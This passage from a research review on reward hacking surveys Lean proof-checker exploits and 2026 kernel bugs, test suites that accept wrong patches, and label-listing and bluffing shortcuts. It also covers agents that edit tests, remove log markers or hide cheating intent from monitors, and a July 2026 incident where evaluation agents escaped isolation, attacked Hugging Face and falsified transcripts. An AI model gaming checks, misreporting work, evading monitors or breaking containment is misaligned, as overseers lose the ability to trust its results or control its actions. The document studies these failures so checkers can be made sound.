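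According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, one of the three proofs was for a MiniF2F problem and two were for PutnamBench problems. The PutnamBench proofs came from the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the trick may explain why this version beat the 671-billion-parameter one on some problems about cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets. DeepSeek's report had discussed that result under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning".

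The larger model apparently did not learn to use this loophole, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues go too far in concluding that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

Fixing Lean does not change a model that has already learned the trick. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran the 7-billion-parameter model on PutnamBench and checked what each compiled proof depended on. With 32 attempts per problem, 4 apparently successful proofs depended on a hidden gap, and with 128 attempts, 8 did. When a tree search guided the attempts, the counts rose to 11 and 19, though Vamshi and Yang do not attribute this to the search itself. All these proofs had compiled and passed a text search for the word `sorry`.

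Two other projects had trouble with different parts of the front end. *Potential tactic bug* (Gittis, 2025) describes a model whose MiniF2F score rose to 99.83% during training, with every proof using the same bug in one tactic. In the published example, the model has to prove that a product of two sums equals 36, and its proof tries to derive $2 < 2$. Lean displayed "No Goals" at the end of the proof, which normally means that nothing remains to be proved. But the kernel had rejected the proof, and Lean showed that error next to the theorem's name.

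The prover in *NanoProof* (2026) found 12 invalid proofs of MiniF2F problems that an older version of the Lean REPL accepted. The REPL is an interface through which programs can run one tactic at a time. That version did not have the kernel check what each tactic produced, and the REPL's developers have since added that check. *NanoProof* also submits every finished proof directly to Lean. This precaution would have exposed the invalid proofs in both projects, because the kernel correctly rejects them.

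### Axioms and compiled code

If a file declares a statement as an axiom, any policy can "prove" the statement by citing the axiom, and Lean's kernel will accept the proof. Ordinary Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a script can reject theorems that use any axiom beyond those three. The list also exposes hidden gaps in a proof, because Lean treats a gap as an axiom. Vamshi and Yang found hidden gaps this way.

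The tactic `native_decide` adds an axiom in a less obvious way. Some statements need only a calculation, such as checking that a large number is prime. The kernel can do the calculation itself, but slowly. `native_decide` instead compiles it to machine code, runs the code and adds the result as an axiom. Trusting the proof then also means trusting the compiler and the libraries that the compiled code uses, which contain far more code than the kernel.

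In October 2025, *Yet another UInt64 miscompilation* (Irving, 2025) reported a bug in Lean that let users prove a contradiction. Lean's kernel correctly calculated the largest 64-bit whole number as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, but the compiled code gave 1. Combining the two results proves that these numbers are equal. A Lean developer posted a fix in under five hours.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) uses a similar mismatch to "prove" a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The security company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method. Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. If the part starts far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition returns an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. An empty string therefore equalled a non-empty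 one. Lean's developers fixed a related memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch within five days. Listing the theorem's axioms in Lean would have shown an extra one from `native_decide`.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise evaluators to ban or restrict `native_decide`. A ban would reject some legitimate work. For example, a proof outline published with *LongCat-Flash-Prover* uses the tactic to show that the least common multiple of 8 and 3 is 24. But this drawback seems minor, because the kernel can easily do a calculation of that size, and a policy can learn to use the kernel instead.

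### The kernel bugs of summer 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The file had no gaps and no extra axioms, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, which the Lean Kernel Arena (a site that tests Lean kernels) describes as an independent proof checker written in Rust.

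The disproof was invalid. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) gives an explanation from Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. Lean lets users define new data types, and for some complicated definitions the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type and checks that instead. If none of the original type's fields used a parameter, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter and the kernel never checked it. A meaningless expression in that parameter could therefore go undetected and lead to a proof of a contradiction.

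Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug on 28 July. De Moura's team pushed a fix one hour later. Lean's release notes (2026) date the patched version to the same day, but Brossard (2026) wrote in a 2 August security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, that no stable release had the fix yet.

This was one of at least eight soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in the kernel and the software around it between 22 July and 21 August. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the last three, which he found using the company's internal models. The table shows how nanoda and *comparator*, Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources, handled six of the eight.

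| Flaw | Fix released | Result of further checking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on one kind of definition | 22 July | Does not get past comparator |
| Unchecked parameter (Collatz) | 28 July | Gets past comparator with Lean's kernel; old nanoda accepted the file because of a separate bug |
| Some type levels misread | 10 August | Gets past comparator unless it also uses a checker such as nanoda |
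| Inconsistent test of equality | 21 August | nanoda rejects both known exploits |
| Faulty test for propositions | 21 August | nanoda accepted the false proof |
| Memory corruption from an overflowing counter | 21 August | nanoda does not have the flaw |

The other two did not get past comparator, according to Lean's notes for version 4.33.0. Lean's developers had fixed both by 10 August.

The equality bug was subtle. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test never accepts unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes fails to identify equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored earlier results and combined them. If it had found that $a = b$ and $b = c$, it accepted $a = c$, even where a direct comparison of $a$ and $c$ would have failed.

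That inference is correct, but it meant that the kernel's result could depend on its earlier comparisons. According to Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, a carefully built input could exploit this to make the kernel generate a rule for recursive definitions whose type did not match how the rule computed, which led to a contradiction. After the fix, the kernel stores only results it reached directly. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* lists four affected versions of Lean, the oldest being 4.28.0.

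These bugs pose little danger to mathematicians who write their own proofs, because only deliberately constructed input triggers them. The Collatz bug, for example, can be triggered only through a *metaprogram*, code that runs inside Lean and can send definitions straight to the kernel. In ordinary Lean source, the front end would have caught the bad expression. But a policy that can write whole Lean files can also write metaprograms, and one of the nine kinds of cheating in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* uses them.

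Still, people working with AI models found these kernel bugs outside training runs. In the four training projects described above, the policies exploited easier targets in the script and the front end. A developer has little reason to worry about the kernel before securing those.

### Checking with a second kernel

Comparator deals with many of the weaknesses outside the kernel. A trusted person writes the theorem statement, and comparator builds the policy's proof in a sandbox, where malicious code can do no damage. It then exports the proof term and replays it outside the sandbox, using Lean's kernel, an external checker or both. It also checks that the proof establishes the trusted statement and uses only permitted axioms. Redefining "divides" should fail because the trusted statement keeps the original meaning.

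Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that comparator does not address the `apply?` bug. That seems doubtful, at least for the version DeepSeek's model exploited. Lean never recorded the theorem, so comparator should have had nothing to export.

Lean's reference manual recommends the comparator tool for high-risk cases, such as prize competitions and "unaligned AI". Reinforcement learning is arguably another such case, whether or not the model is aligned, because it makes huge numbers of attempts and reinforces any that pass.

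A second kernel is a further safeguard. Lean (2026) lists several independent kernels and argues that disagreements between them expose bugs that neither would catch alone. Nanoda rejected the exploits of the equality bug, but the Collatz file shows that two kernels can accept the same false proof without sharing a bug. Nanoda checked the parameter that Lean's kernel ignored, but it failed to check the type name in one kind of expression. The file used that kind of expression as the parameter, so both kernels accepted it. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Gopinathan reported Lean's, and the current versions of both kernels reject the file.

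According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Either way, rewarding an optimiser only when two kernels agree creates an incentive to find invalid proofs that both accept. Developers therefore can't calculate the chance that both kernels fail by multiplying their failure rates, as they could if the failures were independent.

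Kernels can also have the same bug because they share code. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because its developers had copied the relevant part from Lean's official kernel. The faulty test for propositions instead affected nanoda, which accepted the false proof, and Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have that bug. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the reward models in an ensemble can share errors too.

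An independent kernel can also have bugs of its own. Nanoda once accepted a false proof because it compared the rules supplied with a definition against themselves, instead of against the correct rules, which it should have worked out itself. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* now checks every kernel for this mistake.

### How these errors compare with a reward model's

Defenders of formal checking can argue that soundness bugs are few, precise and permanently fixable, whereas a learned reward model's errors are none of these. The argument is strongest on precision. Anyone can rerun a false proof, and developers can trace the failure to particular lines of code. After fixing those lines, they can recheck every stored proof, as Brossard advises for security-critical work, to find which ones depended on the bug. They can also keep the exploit as a test, as the arena does for the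 Collatz bug with *Test "nested-unused-param"*.

When a reward model overrates flattery, its developers can't fix it by correcting a single line of code, as they might with a proof checker. New labels may reduce the error without removing it, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

The claim that soundness bugs are few looks weaker after the summer of 2026. De Moura said of the Collatz bug, "This is going to keep happening" (quoted by Brossard). Other proof assistants have soundness bugs too. Early in 2026, people using Claude found seven in Rocq (formerly Coq). Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) acknowledges that Isabelle, another long-established system, has also had them.

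People now have much better tools for finding old mistakes, so a burst of discoveries doesn't mean that kernels are getting worse. Lean's developers have also added checks that should block whole families of exploits. For example, the kernel now rechecks the recursion rules it generates, according to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0. If a kernel stays small, it should eventually have few bugs left, but a reward model has to score new kinds of text as long as the policy keeps changing.

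But a single soundness bug can do more damage than a single error in a reward model. A reward model that overrates long answers still scores some long answers higher than others, but a policy that can derive a contradiction in Lean can prove every statement, true or false, and collect the full reward each time. A failure this complete is at least easy to notice, as the surge at step 80 was. If a system accepts proofs of both a statement and its negation, its developers know at once that something in the trusted base is broken. A flaw that helps with only a few problems, as the `apply?` bug did, can go unnoticed until somebody reads the proofs.

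Permanently fixing the checker also does not undo the updates the model received from rewarded false proofs, and neither does rechecking stored proofs. Meituan could resume training from a copy of its model saved at step 80, with a better reward. DeepSeek had already released its 7-billion-parameter model, and Vamshi and Yang were still removing its invalid proofs more than a year later.

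## Tests and answer keys, which check only part of the task

Most rewards that developers call verifiable come from answer keys or a handful of tests, not from proofs. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises that researchers often use for training, has only about three tests per exercise. The harm from such limited checking depends on how often wrong responses pass and how often the policy produces right ones.

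### The arithmetic of accepted errors

Suppose 1% of a policy's attempts at a hard task are correct, and the tests pass every correct attempt and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct and pass. Of the other 9,900, 99 also pass. The tests classify 99% of attempts correctly, yet almost half of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

In general, let $p$ be the share of attempts that are correct, $t$ the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Then

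$$\text{share of accepted attempts that are wrong} = \frac{(1-p)f}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

The table gives this share for three checkers that accept every correct attempt.

| Correct attempts | Accepts 0.1% of wrong attempts | Accepts 1% | Accepts 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 8% | 31% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 91% | 98% |

Each column describes one checker, whose reward becomes less trustworthy as the tasks get harder. This is a problem for developers, who want to train on tasks that the policy mostly fails.

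*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies systems that keep generating programs until one passes the tests. Such a system's accuracy can't exceed the share of passing programs that are correct, however many attempts it makes. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, more attempts can never bring it up to the accuracy of a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first try.

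Stroebl and colleagues accepted programs that passed the original tests of two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, then judged them with much larger test suites for the same exercises. Accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. The error rate among accepted programs also rose with the number of attempts allowed, because the models solved the easy exercises early and only the hard ones remained. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for the four models compared.

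### Wrong patches that pass a project's tests

The larger test suites for MBPP have about 100 tests per exercise, which is practical for a function of a few lines. In training for software engineering, each task is an issue reported in a whole project, and the checker runs tests from that project. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of this kind, has 500 issues from Python projects.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write incorrect patches for a sample of 49 of these issues and ran the projects' tests on the patches. The first version of the paper reported that the tests accepted an incorrect patch for 14 issues (28.5%). Rajan later compared the passing patches with the real fixes and found that, for three of those issues, the only patches that passed were the same as the real fix. The corrected figure is 11 issues (22.4%).

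The rate also depends heavily on the attacker and on what counts as incorrect. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, got incorrect patches past the tests on 57.8% of tasks when it could see part of the real fix, and on 32.0% when it could not. For the original attacker, the rate falls to 8.2% if a patch counts as incorrect only when it behaves differently from the real fix on an input that the issue describes. A patch that differs only on other inputs may be a reasonable alternative.

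These figures show what the tests would accept from a model trying to fool them. Rajan also examined what they accept from a model trying to fix the issue, using patches that had already earned a reward in public training data. At least 324 of 5,016 rewarded attempts (6.5%) in SWE-smith's data were wrong fixes, as were at least 9 of 384 (2.3%) in a sample from a newer NVIDIA collection. Language models made these judgements, with no human labels. In two of the nine NVIDIA cases, the tests covered only unrelated changes that the project's developers had made at the same time, so a patch that ignored the issue got full reward.

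Public benchmarks count some incorrect patches as correct. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran patches from the 30 best systems. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed, and the top score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. Earlier studies reviewed in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) found error rates of 7.8% and 12.75% for other sets of patches.

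Stronger tests can also reject correct fixes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that in the first draft of the *SWE-ABS* tests, new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference patch. The researchers revised or removed these tests before the main evaluation. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a similar problem in SWE-Gym, a widely used training set, where the tests for about half the tasks reject a reasonable fix. Training on these tasks rewards a policy for guessing choices that the issue never mentioned.

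OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The second version of SWE-bench Pro came after a 404-hour repair, but Rajan still got incorrect patches past the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One task was to rewrite database queries, and the patch that passed was a table of the 16 queries used in the tests.

### Tests that contradict the task

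A model that writes a table of 16 test queries has clearly exploited the tests, but most wrong patches could be ordinary mistakes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by changing the tests so that no correct program could pass them.

One task asks for a function that counts the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by $k$ and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with $k = 3$, there are two such numbers, 12 and 18. The altered test expects three, so any program that passes it must violate the written description. The instructions tell the model to follow the description, to stop if the tests conflict with it, and not to modify the tests.

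The researchers altered two benchmarks this way, by either changing one expected answer or adding a second test that contradicts an existing one. Models could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems with one changed answer.

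Some models edited the tests, which falls under the problem of agents that can access their scorer. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that recognised the test input, or that counted its own calls so it could return different answers to the same input. One trick was to return an object that compares as equal to anything the test checks it against.

Small changes to the set-up had large effects. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% of them under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On the SWE-bench tasks, the wording mattered less, but letting GPT-5 report a faulty task and stop reduced its pass rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, though it also lowered scores on the original tasks. These results are for 2025 models, and they measure what finished models do, not what they learned from any particular reward.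 But they show that a model can understand the task, see that the tests contradict it, and still write code to pass the tests.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer key checks even less of a response than a test suite does. A student who simplifies $\frac{16}{64}$ by crossing out both sixes gets $\frac{1}{4}$, which is correct. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate one of six kinds of unsound solution they found in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers alone.

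In the most common kind, with 34 cases, the model applied an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by a quantity that might be zero. In 21 cases the model made what the researchers call a *miracle step*, where the correct result appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it. In one of these, the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. It tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the right pair without deriving it and checked it only for $n = 1$.

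The model may have remembered some answers. When the researchers made it answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound solution. The model produced a sound solution to only 26.7% of the 2024 AIME problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Counting correct answers alone would have raised the score by about 30 percentage points.

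Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse because flawed reasoning can easily lead to the right option, as *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) explains. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. If the policy reasons soundly on 10% of attempts and guesses on the rest, then by the formula above, 69% of its rewards go to guesses.

Training on final answers can also make a model's answer depend less on its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at each point and recorded how much its final answer changed. If the answer hardly changes, the model had effectively settled on it before it started to reason. After they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, the reasoning mattered less than before on 19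 of them. On the puzzles where it mattered least after training, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), training models that reason about images raised the share of answers that were correct, but the share that were correct with consistent reasoning stayed the same.

None of this is reward hacking if developers want only the answer, since the model in these experiments did get more answers right. But developers often use answer keys hoping to teach a method that works on new problems, or reasoning that a person can check, and the key doesn't measure either one.

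### A list of labels in place of a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested models on tasks where the method is the whole point. Each task describes some trains and their cars, and says which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a logical rule that separates the two groups. In the simplest example, `train0` has a red car and goes east, and `train1` has a blue car and goes west. The first line below is a rule, which says that a train goes east if it has a red car. The second is a shortcut:

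```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).
eastbound(train0).
```

The second line only repeats the label of `train0`, but both pass a checker that tests whether the answer labels every listed train correctly.

To tell them apart, Helff and colleagues gave every train and car a new name, kept the colours and other properties, and ran the same answer again. The red-car rule still works after `train0` becomes `t1`, but the shortcut fails because `train0` no longer exists. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed before the renaming and failed after it.

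Each model attempted 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. GPT-5 nano used 368 shortcuts and GPT-5 used four. GPT-5 mini used more than 80 at its highest reasoning setting, 32 at medium and none at low. Some shortcuts looked like rules, such as one in which a train goes east if it has any car from a list of particular cars. More than 90% of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the tasks.

The control models, which included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, used no shortcuts, even though they failed most of the hard tasks and so had many chances to list the labels. Helff and colleagues believe these models had no training with verifiable rewards, but OpenAI does not publish how it trained its models. Training with verifiable rewards also doesn't always produce shortcuts. Two open OLMo-3 models had this training and used none, although OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, used 13.

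A controlled experiment gives better evidence that it can. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on these tasks for about 500 steps, one with a checker that used the original names and the other with a checker that used new ones. With the original names, the reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250. Then the reward kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by the end they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. No gap appeared when the checker used new names. The only difference between the two runs was whether the checker accepted a list of labels, so the checker's flaw caused the hacking.

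### Paying for a verdict without evidence

In the train tasks, a stricter checker could detect the shortcut. It is harder to check a claim that a program has no bugs, because no finite set of tests can prove it, whereas one failing input proves that a program has a bug. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied the effects of rewarding both kinds of claim in *Honesty Is a Race*.

Their model reads a Python function and either labels it correct or labels it buggy and gives an input on which the function fails. This input is a *certificate*, evidence that a program can check. The reward is $r$ for a valid failing input, 0 for an invalid one, and $b$ for the verdict "correct". Nothing checks that verdict, so the model receives $b$ even when the function is buggy.

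If the model finds a valid failing input with probability $p$, an honest attempt is worth $pr$ on average and a bluff is worth $b$. Honesty should therefore survive when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

If a certificate and a bluff both receive 1 point, a model that succeeds 70% of the time gets a higher expected reward by bluffing. An honest attempt has the higher expected reward only if the certificate receives more than $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ points. This assumes a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov estimate that dividing by it would lower the threshold for one of their models to 1 point, the same as for a bluff.

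They tested the rule on code, school mathematics and logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts. In the puzzles, they deliberately rewarded one verdict without requiring a proof. No run that started above the threshold ended in bluffing, but in runs that started well below it, honest verdicts almost disappeared. The mathematics version reversed the roles, since the safe answer was "I don't know" and the model could collapse into giving it even for problems it could solve.

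Runs that started just below the threshold could still recover, because the model got better at producing certificates and $p$ rose. In four runs on the easier logic puzzles, with $pr/b = 0.95$, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% and then returned to between 68% and 85%. Four control runs rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward, whether or not the certificate was valid, and all four ended in bluffing. Checking the certificates therefore had an effect beyond setting the average reward, because it rewarded the model for improving them.

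Rewarding certificates much more heavily isn't a safe fix. With $pr/b = 3$, both code models learned to report bugs so often that they called about half of the correct programs buggy. The gradient analysis behind this result is part of the theory of when optimisation amplifies errors.

When models bluffed on the logic puzzles, their internal activations still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle. Before training, the researchers fitted a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads these activations, to tell the two kinds apart. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the same probe still ranked a random pair of puzzles correctly 92% to 99% of the time. This justifies the word "bluff", at least for these puzzles. The experiments used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results rest on a single run.

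### Why hacking is sometimes slow to appear

Other researchers tried to produce reward hacking and mostly failed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberate flaw in their checkers. Some flaws were trivial to exploit, such as a checker that accepted any program containing a certain comment. Others required the program to alter its inputs so that the expected outputs would match cases it already knew. Each problem contained a hint that could in principle let a model work out the flaw.

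EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried many variations of the method. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for hacks. In one run, the gap between the flawed checker's reward and a secure checker's grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward itself. Much of that gap came from genuine attempts at the task that had bugs the tests missed.

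Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, focused on honest mistakes. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP exercises for 400 steps, one with the original three or so tests per exercise and the other with about 100 other tests. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds. The copy with few tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training, but the two were only 0.2 points apart on new exercises. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite did not clearly grow. About half of these failures were real bugs, and most of the rest came from faults in the larger suite.

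The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, so Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded existing errors and did not introduce new ones. Samples from the untrained model also predicted which exercises would have these errors. On exercises where the untrained model had written wrong programs that passed the tests, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the other exercises.

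These results seem to conflict with the shortcuts and bluffs above, but the tasks differ in ways that probably matter. One difference is whether the same trick works on every problem. A policy that learns to list labels on one train task can do so on all of them, and a policy can answer "correct" for any program. Wrong MBPP programs, by contrast, have little in common. In the largest group of errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so reinforcing one would do little to encourage the others. EleutherAI's 26 flaws were also spread over different problems, and a comment that gets past one checker does not work on another.

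Another difference is how well honest work is rewarded. When a correct program and a wrong one both pass, GRPO reinforces them equally, so the wrong one doesn't become more likely relative to the correct one. A shortcut gains an advantage when honest attempts fail, as they usually did on the hardest training tasks, or when it is rewarded more reliably than they are, as bluffing is below the threshold.

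How often a model hacks also depends on the model. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, both found about 35% of them. When it did not, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% and Qwen fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that this weaker tendency to carry hacking over to new problems is also why Qwen was so slow to learn it in reinforcement learning.

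Longer training could still change these results, and Zhang limits the claims to small models trained for up to 400 steps. But Helff and colleagues' model began to hack after about 250 steps, so short training can't be the whole explanation. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time. A useful test would be to give EleutherAI's Qwen models a single easy exploit that works on every problem. If the explanation here is right, they should learn it much faster than they learned the original 26.

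## Agents that can reach or study their scorer

A policy learns a hack most easily when one trick works on every problem, and interfering with the scorer often does. A model can do this when it works as an *agent*, running commands and editing files over many steps, on a machine with access to the scorer.

Suppose a checker requires a sorting function's output to be an ordered permutation of its input. This rule fully defines correct sorting, but an agent could still pass without sorting anything. It could replace the test lists with lists that are already in order, so that a function that returns its input would pass. It could also edit the checker's code so that every program passes, or write "pass" in the file where the training system reads the result.

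### Exploiting a rule and tampering with it

In 2017 Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave a mathematical account of agents that may receive the wrong reward. Each state $s$ of the world has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$, but the agent observes

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

where the corruption function $C_s$ changes the reward in some states and leaves it alone in others. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, $C_s$ turns any true reward into the maximum of 1.

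"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent cannot reliably do well if it knows nothing about where the corruption lies. A policy's *regret* is the true reward it loses compared with the best possible policy, and every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. For example, a robot may get high reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. If the robot doesn't know this, leaving the shower to bake cakes is no safer, because the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

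The robot learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it gets no evidence that the shower's high reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend *decoupled feedback*, which lets an agent learn about a state from another source, such as a person's careful evaluation of what the robot did.

Their account covers badly chosen rewards as well as broken or hijacked ones. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates the two. It defines *reward tampering* as inappropriately influencing the reward process itself, either the reward function or the information it receives. This excludes gaming a reward function that runs exactly as written. By this definition, the Dafny program that returned 0 for every cowbell problem exploited a weak rule, while the models in *ImpossibleBench* that edited their tests were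 tampering.

One way to tell the two problems apart is to score the agent's work again on a clean machine, using the original scorer and inputs. The cowbell program would pass again, but work that passed only because of edited tests would fail. The problems also need different remedies. A better postcondition would have rejected the cowbell program, but it would not protect a test file from being edited.

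The 2019 paper illustrates tampering with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. The reward function that actually runs is

$$R = \theta_d \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_r \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

where $\theta_d$ and $\theta_r$ can each be +1 or −1. At first the function wrongly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. A user corrects it if the agent passes by, but the agent can also step on squares that flip the two numbers. An agent that maximises the reward it observes sets both to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2, although the intended reward is 0. The diamond alone would have been worth 1 to the designers.

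Everitt and colleagues looked for designs that give an agent no reason to change its own reward function. In one, which they trace to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, the agent judges its plans by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by giving itself a more generous one later. But it may have a reason to avoid the user, since a correction would stop it from collecting rocks. In the example, such an agent keeps its faulty function and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though no later change could affect its behaviour, it neither avoids the user nor steps on the squares, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

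Developers do not usually train language models this way. GRPO reinforces whatever came before a high reward, so an agent that happens to earn one by tampering becomes more likely to tamper again. Preventing this then depends on keeping the scorer, and everything it reads, out of the agent's reach.

### Two coding agents that defeated their checks

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that improves by rewriting its own program, while the language model inside it stays fixed. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high benchmark scores and few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system tests the new agent and archives it if it can still edit a codebase. Over 80 steps, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agents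 could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

However, they could change what a check received. Some agents reported running tests that they had not run, so the researchers had the system try to reduce these false reports. Their check relied on special markers in each agent's tool-use log. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. This made the false reports undetectable without changing the check's code. A program that selects agents by score alone would have counted this as a successful repair.

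In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a reasoning model learned to tamper with its tests during reinforcement learning. The model was being trained on programming tasks scored by unit tests. It found two ways to stop the tests from running properly, so the system recorded a pass for work the model had not done. Both methods worked across its coding tasks, which fits the idea that policies learn general tricks fastest.

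The model often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat. A second language model that monitored this reasoning caught 95% of the hacks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the first model for reasoning that the monitor flagged. After enough of this training, it still hacked but no longer wrote down its intention.

### The July 2026 evaluation incident

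In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal evaluation in which agents had to exploit particular weaknesses in software and submit a *flag*, a piece of data that proves success. Some of the agents escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days at OpenAI, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

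Most of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had accidentally been given an unsolvable task. Within hours, agents had worked out the flags without completing the tasks. Submitting those flags would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also examine the record of their actions. They spent much of the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked and to defeat this supposed check.

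Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. This figure is approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and their data missed some of the activity.

Comparing a flag with a stored value is about as objective as a check can be, and no agent needed to fool the comparison. But the flag was a proxy for exploiting the intended weakness, and most of the damage happened because the agents believed someone might notice they had obtained the flag without doing so.

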